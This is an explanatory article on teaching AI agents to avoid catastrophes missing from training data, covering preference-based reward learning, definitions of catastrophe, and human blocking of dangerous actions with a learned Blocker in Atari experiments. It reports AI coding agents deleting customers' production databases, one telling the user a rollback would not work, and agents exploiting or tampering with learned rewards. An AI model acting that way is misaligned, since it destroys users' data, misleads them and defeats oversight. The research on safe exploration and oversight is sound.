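# Teaching AI to avoid catastrophes that never appear in its training data

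## Why a disaster missing from the data is missing from the learned preferences

Many AI systems learn what people want from human judgements, because people can recognise the goal but nobody has managed to write it down as a program. People compare two examples of the system's behaviour, or rate it, or correct it, and a neural network learns to predict their verdicts. The system then acts in ways that the network predicts people will judge well. Developers train both chatbots and robots this way. But people can judge only what they are shown, and the examples hardly ever include the worst outcomes. This problem belongs to a wider subject called safe exploration, which is about how an agent can learn about its world without doing serious harm on the way.

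### Agents, rewards and trial and error

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a game-playing program or a delivery robot. At each step the agent is in some state, meaning the situation in as much detail as matters for what happens next. It takes an action, and the action leads to a new state. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. A sequence of states, together with the actions the agent took in them, is a trajectory. Designers express what counts as doing well by attaching a number, the reward, to each step, and the rewards along a trajectory add up to its return. (Many algorithms count later rewards slightly less than earlier ones, but nothing below depends on that.)

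Reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high return by trial and error. The agent starts by acting more or less at random, observes which actions lead to reward, and shifts its policy towards them. In a video game, errors do no harm. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) remarks that researchers do not mind if their agents die millions of times before mastering a game.

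### Learning the reward from comparisons

It is hard to write a good reward function for tasks such as clearing a table or scrambling an egg. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a network to learn the reward from human judgments instead. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour and either picked the better clip or called the two equal, taking three to five seconds on average. The network, called a reward model, learned from their answers to score each step of behaviour, and the agent was trained on those scores in place of a true reward. The process repeated as the agent produced new clips, people compared them and the network was refitted. Between fifteen minutes and five hours of human feedback was enough for most of the simulated robot tasks and Atari games in the study, and about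 an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

The step from choices to scores rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts by giving every item a positive strength p. The chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's share of the two strengths, p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as the exponential of a score lets the scores take any value, negative ones included. For two trajectories with returns R(A) and R(B), this gives

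P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The formula depends only on the difference between the returns. If the returns are equal, it predicts that each option will be chosen half the time. If A's return is higher by 1, it predicts that A will be chosen 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings is used to predict who will win.

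Training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the answers. Let μ be 1 if the person chose A, 0 if the person chose B and 0.5 if the person had no preference, the coding that Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) use in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

L = − Σ [ μ · ln P(A preferred to B) + (1 − μ) · ln P(B preferred to A) ]

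where the sum runs over all the comparisons. In words, the network pays for each clear choice according to how unlikely it had thought that choice. A choice to which it gave a 73% chance costs 0.31, and one to which it gave a 5% chance costs 3.0. A small loss and a high likelihood of the observed answers are the same thing.

### A staircase that no label covers

Suppose a delivery robot works on one floor of an office building, and people have compared its routes there. None of those routes goes near a staircase. Here are two candidates for what people want:

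Stair-blind reward = −(minutes) − 2 × (bumps into furniture)

Stair-averse reward = −(minutes) − 2 × (bumps into furniture) − 100 × (drives onto the stairs)

The last term is 1 if the robot drives onto the stairs and 0 otherwise. The first three routes below have labels. The last two are for a new delivery one floor down.

| Route | Labelled | Minutes | Bumps | Stairs | Stair-blind return | Stair-averse return |
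|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | yes | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Courtyard | yes | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Canteen | yes | 3 | 1 | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Staircase | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −101 |
| Lift | no | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose people prefer the corridor to the courtyard, the corridor to the canteen, and the courtyard to the canteen. Under both reward functions, the return differences are 1, 2 and 1, so the formula gives these preferences probabilities of 0.731, 0.881 and 0.731. The likelihood of all three together is the product, 0.47, and the loss is 0.75.

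More labels of the same kind cannot show which of the two reward functions is right. The last term is zero for any route that avoids the stairs, so both functions give the same difference in return between any two such routes, and therefore the same probability for every possible answer. The odds between the two functions stay the same however many comparisons are added. This is also true if the penalty is 10,000 instead of 100, or if it is a bonus. Held-out comparisons, the usual test of a reward model, would not separate the candidates either if they come from the same floor.

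The robot's best route depends on which reward is correct. Under the stair-blind reward it is the staircase, which scores −1 against the lift's −4. Under the stair-averse reward it is the lift, which scores −4 against the staircase's −101. Taking the lift when the stair-blind reward is correct therefore loses only 3 points, while taking the stairs when the stair-averse reward is correct loses 97.

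Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, describe the same problem for hand-written reward functions. Their designer tests a robot on grass and dirt, and the robot later meets lava. A reward that ignores lava and one that penalises it produce identical behaviour in every lava-free test. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give the general result. Even infinitely many comparisons, covering every trajectory that can occur from the starting states, leave the reward free to vary on every transition (a step from a state through an action to the next state) that the agent cannot reach from there. They describe such a reward as determined only up to a "mask" over those transitions. If a robot is confined to one floor without stairs, for example, the comparisons cannot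 determine its reward for moving on a staircase.

Comparisons can teach a system to avoid a disaster if they include it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) shows that people's choices completely determine the best policy if they see everything that happens, answer as the formula assumes and compare all the trajectories. In the example, a single comparison of the staircase with the lift would provide most of the missing information. Christiano and colleagues allow for careless raters by assuming that one answer in ten is random. Even then, one vote for the lift multiplies the odds in favour of the stair-averse reward by about ten, and two votes multiply them by about a hundred, which is more than a million answers about corridors would do.

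### How planning leads the agent into the gap

A real reward model still assigns a number to the staircase, even though no label covers it, and that number depends on how the network generalizes to an unfamiliar picture. Skalse and colleagues note that when an agent can reach very different states in deployment than in training, no guarantee is possible, and the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in way of extending patterns. This bias may happen to help. A network that has learned to give low reward to drops from tables might also give low reward to stairs, but the labels don't guarantee that it will.

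The general problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets later. Some shift comes from outside, as when the robot gets a delivery on another floor. Training also causes shift, because people compare behaviour from one policy and the agent then behaves differently after optimising the learned reward. The reward model therefore has to extrapolate, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. Optimisation also steers the agent towards situations that the reward model scores too high. If the model overrates the staircase, the robot goes there, while underrating it makes the robot miss a shortcut. In experiments reported in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), optimising a mistaken learned reward drove the policy away from the reward's training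 data, towards behaviour with high predicted reward but low true reward.

Christiano and colleagues used a good remedy for ordinary mistakes. They kept collecting comparisons while the agent trained, so when the agent found a loophole, people saw clips of the behavior and marked it down. This remedy can't prevent the first fall down a staircase, because people would see clips of the fall only after it happened.

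Robot reward models show this pattern. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, tested three of them on videos that human evaluators had already scored. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models' rankings of pairs of videos matched the human rankings 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, they matched 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, a two-armed robot was instructed to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high rewards.

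Tian and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to training data that consist mostly of successes. In their second experiment, they gave examples of robot failures to one of the models, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5. Written descriptions brought no significant gain, but videos of failures with moment-by-moment scores raised accuracy by about 10%, even on the hardest tasks. So, at least in this model, examples of failure supplied something that general pretraining had not, even though web data include plenty of accidents. The gain on the hardest tasks also suggests that difficulty alone doesn't explain the drop. However, these failures were mostly spills, drops and knocks, which a laboratory can film without serious harm.

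Such examples are scarce. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and found that the large robot datasets hold mostly successful demonstrations, although newer ones add failures (one has about 5,000). They warn that adding more successes may not move the boundary between acceptable and failed behaviour, which is the same problem as in the staircase result, but in a messier setting. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) reports that in a simulated navigation task, reward models from earlier methods did not learn to recognise any unsafe states, and the agents that relied on them failed 75% of the time.

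### The dilemma

The natural response is to go and get the missing labels. Three premises stand in the way:

1. Trial and error needs the error.
2. Demonstrators steer clear of disaster.
3. Staging a disaster for labelling is itself a disaster.

Saunders and colleagues argue that an agent that learns purely from experience, with no prior knowledge and no model of its world, will avoid a harmful action only after trying that action or a similar one. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that has to go over a cliff before the agent learns to keep away from cliffs. A good simulator, where one exists, would let the agent make its errors harmlessly. Saunders and colleagues doubt that one will exist for many tasks involving people, where safety matters most, because it would have to predict how humans change their behaviour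 in response to the machine.

Demonstrations fail for a different reason, which is that competent demonstrators avoid disasters. A good driver can record thousands of hours of driving without going near a cliff. The agent could infer something from this, because the driver could have gone to the places that never appear and did not. But Skalse and colleagues show that for states an optimal demonstrator never visits, the demonstrations leave the reward nearly unconstrained, provided that going there does not become the better choice. The recordings can therefore be the same whether a place is slightly unpleasant or deadly. Curation then removes much of what does go wrong. Tian and colleagues report that builders of robot datasets deliberately filter out failures, because the usual training method copies whatever is in the data.

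A person can compare two trajectories only if somebody has carried them out or simulated them. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) point out in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* that carrying them out can be unsafe. Their method replays old recordings, which is safe but limits the comparisons to events that someone recorded. The third premise, about staging, is weaker for small harms, since a laboratory can knock over a bowl on purpose. It holds for a catastrophe, which is an outcome that the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even once during training.

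Imitating a careful demonstrator does not solve the problem, because small copying errors lead the agent into situations the demonstrator never showed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that with continuous actions, such as steering angles, these errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task unless the demonstrations are varied enough or the policy takes a more complex form. Hand-written rules do not solve it either, because the people who write them must foresee every kind of accident and weigh it correctly. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) checked nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and found that seven scored a drive that crashes halfway above a car that stays parked.

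Researchers have taken two main ways out: human blocking of dangerous actions, and human judgement of invented trajectories.

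## What counts as a catastrophe, and who can see it coming

Both approaches depend on a person who can tell a catastrophe from an ordinary mistake. Some researchers make this distinction by asking whether the overseer would ever accept the action, and others by asking whether anyone can undo the harm.

### Unacceptable or irreparable

Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one the overseer considers unacceptable even once. They deliberately leave the overseer to decide which actions qualify. For example, a car that is learning to drive may go too slowly, which is merely a poor choice, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once.

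Paul Christiano's essay *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) starts from nearly the same idea and adds that someone judging a record of what an agent saw and did should mark it catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision in a situation that could plausibly arise. If a lorry crashes through the office wall and knocks the delivery robot down the stairs, the outcome is bad, but the robot made no bad decision. A commenter on the essay points out that one can imagine a world that produces any given outcome whatever the agent does, so if outcomes alone counted, no agent could qualify as safe.

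*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) defines a catastrophe as any irreparable harm. Its examples include cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, but also a serious medical error, a crashed robotic vehicle and a discriminatory prison sentence. A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), explains that the definition focuses on irreparable harm because nearly all learning theory assumes an agent can make up for any error by doing well later, and a car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

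Most disasters meet both definitions, but some meet only one. In July 2025 an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive called this "unacceptable" and said it should never be possible. The agent had told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data by hand. The deletion was therefore a catastrophe by the overseer's standard but not by the standard of irreparable harm. The same is true of moving the paddle to the bottom of the screen in the Pong experiment by Saunders and colleagues, who declared that area off limits although going there does no harm in the game.

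The opposite case is irreparable harm that the overseer accepts. If a driver steers into a wall to avoid a child, the car is wrecked for good, but any sensible overseer would approve. Discriminatory sentencing is a more troubling example. Prisoners cannot get back the years they lose, yet a supervisor who shares the bias, or who reviews one sentence at a time and never sees the pattern, will approve every sentence.

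Sometimes nobody knows at first whether harm is irreparable. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to the cloud provider, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that the provider first indicated it could not recover the data, then restored it within days, apparently in full. In the meantime, rental firms had lost reservations, and some could not find records for people arriving to pick up cars.

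An overseer who blocks actions has to decide before an action takes effect and cannot wait days to see the outcome, so the overseer's definition is the one that training labels can follow. Irreparability helps determine whether a system needs special methods at all. If a backup can restore everything, the agent can make the mistake, people can label it as a mistake, and ordinary feedback is enough. The dilemma about missing labels applies fully only to harm that is both unacceptable and irreparable.

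Plaut and colleagues also rely on a person, although their standard of irreparable harm sounds more objective. They measure the agent against a mentor it can ask for help, and they count only the risk it runs beyond the mentor's own. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

### Hard and soft constraints

Under a hard constraint, the agent must not cause a catastrophe even once. A soft constraint is meant to keep catastrophes rare, usually by subtracting a penalty from the agent's reward for each one. Rahtz and colleagues note that most research on safe exploration uses soft constraints.

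The delivery robot's penalty of 100 for going down the stairs is a soft constraint. Suppose the robot can cut past the top of the staircase in one minute, with a 1% risk of falling, or take the lift in four minutes. The shortcut's expected return is −1 − 0.01 × 100 = −2, which beats the lift's −4, so the robot takes the shortcut. Over a hundred deliveries, the chance of at least one fall is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Under any finite penalty, the robot will still accept a small enough risk of falling to save time. A penalty of 10,000, for example, would rule out this shortcut but allow an equally fast one with a risk of one in 10,000.

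Plaut and colleagues build the repeated risk into the agent's objective. Let μₜ be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through T steps is then the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

and the agent has to make this product large. A low average risk isn't enough. An agent that runs a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps still has a 63% chance of catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues therefore ask that the total extra risk, and not just the average per step, shrink towards zero as the task gets longer.

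An agent can be guaranteed to avoid every catastrophe during training only under strong assumptions. In Luo and Ma's *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021), the agent starts with a policy that is safe but does little, and widens it step by step without entering any forbidden state. The user must list the forbidden states in advance, and the agent needs a model whose predictions always include what really happens next. Christiano's essay is less strict in that it proposes scoring an agent by two separate numbers, the probability of catastrophe and the reward if none occurs, so that good performance cannot hide a high risk.

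Another weakness of a soft penalty is that an agent that learns it from experience can forget it. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, found that agents that had learned to avoid a disaster gradually returned to it once their stored recent experience no longer contained any examples. They compare this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember not to.

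### Dangers that the last action can still avert

A catastrophe is locally avoidable if changing the last action before it would avert it. For example, when the Pong paddle is about to enter the forbidden zone, moving it up keeps it out. Losing a point is generally not locally avoidable, because the decisive error may come hundreds of frames before the ball gets past the paddle. Saunders and colleagues tested blocking only on locally avoidable catastrophes. For these, the overseer needs to recognize the danger and supply an action that prevents it, but needs no skill at the game.

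In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) call a state irrecoverable if nothing bad has happened yet but every possible sequence of actions leads to an unsafe state. Their example is a car that is going too fast to stop for a pedestrian. Suppose its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second it needs 25 metres to stop, so if a pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead, a collision is already certain. At 10 metres per second it needs only about 6 metres and can stop in time. A still picture of the road would look the same in both cases, so a person couldn't tell from it whether the car could stop.

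How far ahead an agent must look depends on how long the doomed period lasts. For the car, this is at most the time it takes to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume that some number of steps H is enough for every danger in the task, and they work out how large a penalty must be to make unsafe actions unattractive. In their set-up an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there and pays a cost C at every step from then on. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for a factor γ of the step before, the condition is

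C > 1/γᴴ − 1

With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 0.11 is enough when disaster follows within 10 steps. When it may take 300 steps, as with the lost point in Pong, the penalty has to be above 19. Prediction also gets harder, because each predicted step feeds into the next and small errors grow. Thomas and colleagues looked ten steps ahead in their tests on simulated robots, where the main danger was falling over.

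A person doesn't always have to spot the point of no return. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. Once it yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, the sweets will spill whatever it does next, although none has left the bag. Their method needs labels only for the visible spill and works backwards from there. Let ℓ(s) be negative if state s shows a spill and positive otherwise. The method then computes a value V for each state:

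V(s) = min { ℓ(s), the highest V that any action can reach from s }

V(s) is the lowest value ℓ will reach from state s if the robot acts as safely as it can. For the yanked bag, ℓ is positive because the failure hasn't happened yet, but V is negative because the robot can no longer prevent it. A robot that used this calculation as a safety check had 63.6% fewer failures than one that only imitated demonstrations.

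This makes some hard-to-judge dangers easy to judge. But the calculation runs inside a world model, a simulator learned from recordings that included unsafe demonstrations. Those were acceptable to collect because they only spilled sweets. A real catastrophe couldn't be staged for training, so the simulator would have to predict the consequences of a dangerous action missing from its recordings.

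### Cliff edges and porcelain cups

Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether a catastrophe was at most a set number of steps away. The classifier helped when that number was large enough for the agent to avoid the catastrophe. When the number was too small, the warnings came only where catastrophe was already inevitable, and they seemed to make no difference.

A near-unsafe state is safe but visibly close to an unsafe one. For example, a robot standing a metre from a cliff edge is still safe, but a person who sees the picture will know that it should go no further. These states are valuable because people can visit and film them without harm, so the recordings can show the edge without anyone having to fall. Rahtz and colleagues say that their method of judging invented trajectories relies on these states to some extent.

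Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot that holds a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The situation can change from safe to unsafe almost instantly. A person could mark every moment of holding the cup as dangerous, but then the robot could never carry one across the kitchen. They suggest practising with plastic cups and hoping that what the robot learns carries over to porcelain. They add that drops may be of little concern if the robot keeps close to behaviour that people have approved, such as carrying the cup with the gripper closed. This approach fails when the danger lies on the way to the goal, as in one of their own test environments.

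The cup's fall is still locally avoidable, since the robot only has to keep its grip. With the speeding car, the gap visibly closes, but the last action cannot prevent the crash. This difference affects which method to choose. An overseer who blocks actions sees the proposed action as well as the situation, and "open the gripper" is plainly wrong above a stone floor. The command that deleted the PocketOS database was also plainly wrong, although the database looked normal a second earlier. A reward model that scores single pictures, like the one Rahtz and colleagues trained, does not receive the proposed action, so it cannot detect the danger until the cup is already falling.

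Whether a system can see a danger coming can also depend on its sensors. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot tilt an opaque bottle that might be empty or full of rice. A camera shows the spill when it happens but not whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, a camera-only world model put the chance of a spill below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made that mistake only once.

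### Dangers that people cannot recognise

Judging invented trajectories and blocking both assume that a person can recognise danger when shown it. Rahtz and colleagues say they assume only that a human can recognise a trajectory that contains an unsafe state or is heading towards one. For example, anyone can see that sweets have spilled, even without a formula for "spilled" in terms of positions and speeds.

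The premise fails if the person can't see the evidence. In another experiment by Kim and colleagues, a robot held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A safety filter with an ordinary colour camera failed in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera succeeded every time. They estimated that a colour image removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, and an infrared image removed 80%. A classifier using colour alone was right 87% of the time, but only because most moments were safe. When safe and overheated moments counted equally, its accuracy was 63%, compared with 50% for guessing. The experiment tested machines, but a person watching the same colour video would lack the same evidence.

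More careful judging cannot close that gap. Suppose 100 situations look identical and 10 of them are dangerous. A judge can allow them all and miss the 10 dangers, or refuse them all and block 90 harmless situations. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) makes this point about robots' safety filters. If a safe and an unsafe state look the same to a filter, one that rarely lets danger through must refuse both. Better sensors help, even if the model has them only during training. Kim and colleagues found that a model trained with extra sensors was safer when it later had only a colour camera, though it was also more cautious.

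Other dangers are in plain view, but people do not understand them. In one of Rahtz and colleagues' environments, the distance between two red blocks set the agent's reward, so an agent that bumped into a block was tampering with its own reward. People could mark this as unsafe because they knew what the blocks were for. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future AI systems may find ways to tamper that do harm because people cannot recognise them. Christiano raises the same objection to a human judge, since a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look inoffensive. He proposes that people judge together with AI assistants, as a team more competent than the system in training. The method then depends on people being able to trust the assistants' account of dangers that they cannot see for themselves.

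People can mislabel even obvious dangers. In a study by Saunders and colleagues using the Atari game Road Runner, the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, and two of the researchers acted as overseers. When the classifier trained on their decisions failed, they found mistakes among the 20,000 frames they had labelled. They spent twenty minutes correcting the labels and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

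## Blocking dangerous actions and training a classifier on the blocks

When companies began testing self-driving cars on public roads, they put a safety driver in each car to take control before an accident. In the 2017 talk *Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans said that Google's cars averaged 5,128 miles per intervention in 2016 and Mercedes's averaged 2. The same year as the talk, Saunders, Evans and colleagues applied this idea to agents that learn by trial and error. In their method, human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), a person blocks the agent's dangerous actions for a few hours. A classifier trained on those blocks then does the blocking instead.

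### How blocking produces labels

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) had described the blocking half of the method a few months earlier. In its example, an agent moves around a grid where reaching the goal earns 1 point and stepping into lava loses 200. If the agent tries to step into lava, the overseer keeps it where it is and sends it a reward of −200 or lower. The agent never touches the lava, but it still becomes less likely to try that step again.

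The overseer can block catastrophes using only rough estimates. If it can estimate the long-run value of every action to within β, it can block any action that looks more than 2β worse than the best-looking one. This rule never blocks the truly best action, because the estimate for that action is at most β too low and the estimate for a rival is at most β too high, so it looks at most 2β worse. By the same reasoning, an action that gets through is at most 4β worse than the best. In the lava world, an overseer whose estimates are off by as much as 49 points would still block every step into lava, because 4 × 49 = 196 is less than 200. Catastrophes are easier to block than ordinary mistakes because they are so much worse than the alternatives.

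On a small grid, the overseer could list the forbidden steps. A video game produces too many pictures for a list, so HIRL needs a way to extend the overseer's judgement to new pictures.

In HIRL, the agent in state s proposes an action a, and the person sees both before the agent acts. A safe action goes through. If the action is catastrophic, the person sends a safe action a\* instead, and the agent receives a penalty r\* in place of the reward. Suppose the delivery robot is at the top of the staircase and proposes to drive forward. The person makes it stop, and the robot's learning algorithm records −100 for "forward", even though the robot never fell.

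The system also records the state, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it, which serves as the label. Because the person labels the action before it is carried out, HIRL can collect examples of dangerous actions without staging disasters.

Once the person has made enough decisions, the researchers pause the game and train the Blocker, a neural network that receives the picture and the proposed action and predicts whether the person would block the action. It gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and stops every action that scores above a chosen threshold. A false negative, which lets a catastrophe happen, is much worse than a false positive, which stops a harmless move and may lose the agent a few points. The threshold should therefore be lower than 0.5, which would treat both kinds of error alike. If the lowest score among the known dangerous actions is 0.08, for example,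 the threshold has to be below 0.08, even if that stops many safe moves. Saunders and colleagues suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the agent can learn the task.

The person stops supervising once the Blocker performs well on decisions held back from its training. From then on, the Blocker gives the penalties and checks every action, even after the agent has mastered the task.

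This method depends on four conditions. The person must be fast enough to stop an action before it takes effect. The danger must be locally avoidable, meaning that replacing one action averts it. The Blocker must generalise from the blocks in its training data to dangers that look somewhat different. It must also withstand an agent that gains from its errors, because such an agent will learn to repeat any dangerous action the Blocker fails to block.

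### The Atari experiments

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games and counted one outcome in each as a catastrophe. The overseers watched every frame for about 4.5 hours per game. The Blocker then supervised the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaces a blocked action | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | "Up" | No catastrophes |
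| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on the first level | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. HIRL cut that rate by a factor of 50, but agents still died once every 10,000 frames. A short version of the study that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018 covers only Pong and Space Invaders, so it makes HIRL look more effective than the full study does.

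The agents still learned to play with blocking. In an early draft that Evans presented, the Pong agent with a Blocker ended with a slightly lower score than one without, because the Blocker also blocked some safe moves, as expected with a low threshold.

These results are little evidence of whether a person can intervene fast enough, because the researchers slowed the games down for the overseers, which can't be done with real traffic. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that even a safety driver can find it hard to notice a problem and intervene in time. The researchers also left out dangers that are not locally avoidable, so the results provide no evidence about those. Evans gives a truck speeding on a slippery road as an example of a danger that is hard to block, and suggests that overseers leave a safety margin by blocking well before an action becomes dangerous. A margin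 would also allow for some human error, and it might give the Blocker a simpler boundary to learn.

In Space Invaders, blocking made it harder to collect labels. The agent starts each game on the left of the screen. After a person had blocked it from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it got no penalties, and for many games it never went under the other two. The person would have had to watch for a very long time to collect examples of those barriers, so the researchers started some games in the centre or on the right. They could do this because they knew where the barriers were, but an overseer who didn't know where the dangers were would not know where to start the agent.

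### Why a penalty alone was not enough

The Blocker both stops the agent and penalises it. If the penalty were enough to teach the agent, the Blocker, like the human, would no longer be needed. To test this, Saunders and colleagues trained agents under the same human oversight at first, then penalised them without blocking their actions.

In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty for a catastrophe was so large that no score could make up for it. In Pong, it exceeded the agent's best total for a whole game by 46 points. An ideal learner would therefore have stopped causing catastrophes after a few. The penalised agents caused far fewer than agents with no oversight, but in all three games they kept causing them, and the rate did not seem to be falling towards zero. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence because the learning algorithm there reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty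 could not outweigh the points an agent might gain.

There were two likely explanations for the Pong agent's catastrophic moves. Its algorithm, A3C, gives each action a probability and draws one at random, so the agent might occasionally have drawn a catastrophic action by chance. Or it might have been forgetting what it had learned. The researchers tested these explanations on the agent that had a Blocker, by counting the catastrophic moves it proposed and the Blocker stopped. They turned off the random draws, so that the agent always chose its most probable action, and stopped it from learning by setting the learning rate to zero.

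| How the agent chooses | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per game (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | on | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable action | on | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Random draw | off | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable action | off | 0 (0) |

While the agent was still learning, removing the random draws made the attempts more frequent. With learning switched off, the attempts fell by three quarters if the random draws were kept and to zero if they were removed. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, the probability its network gave to a catastrophic move kept moving between one in a billion, which is appropriate, and 0.3, which soon leads to another attempt. Saunders and colleagues conclude that forgetting caused the repeated catastrophes. Random draws add a little, since a few attempts remained when learning was off but the draws were kept. Switching off learning is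 not a reliable cure, because the probability might be high at that moment.

Lipton and colleagues also saw agents return to disasters they had learned to avoid, and attribute this forgetting to the weights a neural network shares across all states. If an agent instead keeps a table with a separate entry for each state, learning about other states leaves the entry for a cliff edge unchanged. In a neural network, once the agent stays away from the cliff, training on other states changes the same weights and can gradually overwrite what the network had learned about the cliff.

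Lipton and colleagues built a toy game to show this. A player on a hill earns more the higher it stands but falls off if it goes too far to the right. The best policy is to turn back at a certain height. Their agent learned this quickly, but after further training it always moved right.

Current algorithms still forget in this way. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in four kinds of parking space, one after another. Two of the three algorithms lost the first skill soon after training moved on to the second. The third, which stores its last million steps and keeps training on them, kept the first skill until newer data began to replace the old. All three did about as well on each task when trained on a mix of all four as when trained on that task alone, so the networks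 had enough capacity for every task. The study tested parking skills, not catastrophes, but the cause of the forgetting appears to be the same.

Storing past catastrophes and replaying them during training may not be enough to prevent new ones. Lipton and colleagues tried replaying them more often, and their agents did no better. Their danger classifier learns from a permanent store of dangerous states, but it needs some catastrophes to happen first.

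The Blocker avoids the problem of forgetting because nobody trains it after the handover. If the agent's aversion to a dangerous move fades, the Blocker can still block the move. This is a good reason to keep the Blocker on permanently, but any gap in its knowledge will also remain unless someone retrains it.

### How far the Blocker generalises

In Evans's early draft, the Pong Blocker stopped every attempted catastrophe over ten million frames. The test was smaller than the frame count suggests, because once the agent had learned the game, it proposed a catastrophic move only about once in 100,000 frames, leaving the Blocker only about a hundred to stop.

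Saunders and colleagues also tested the same Blocker on agents it had not been used with before. Some were A3C agents with different network designs, and one used Double DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action and usually takes the highest. Another, which they called "catastrophe loving", had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe, and the agents still mastered Pong. The result with the catastrophe-loving agent is the most convincing evidence, because that agent had learned to seek out moves that other agents rarely propose.

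Evans also examined what the Pong Blocker had learned by plotting its scores over one game against the paddle's distance from the zone. The training data held no frames with a distance below 20 on the plot's scale, because the overseer had always stepped in early. The Blocker stopped "down" moves just above 20 and mostly let them through beyond 23. Below 20, it still stopped every "down" move, although with less confidence. It also stopped most "up" moves there, even though moving up takes the paddle away from danger. So the Blocker generalised to positions missing from its training data, and its mistakes there were to block safe moves. But the rule it had to learn was very simple. A network with two hidden layers of ten units each needed only about 120 labelled catastrophes to learn it.

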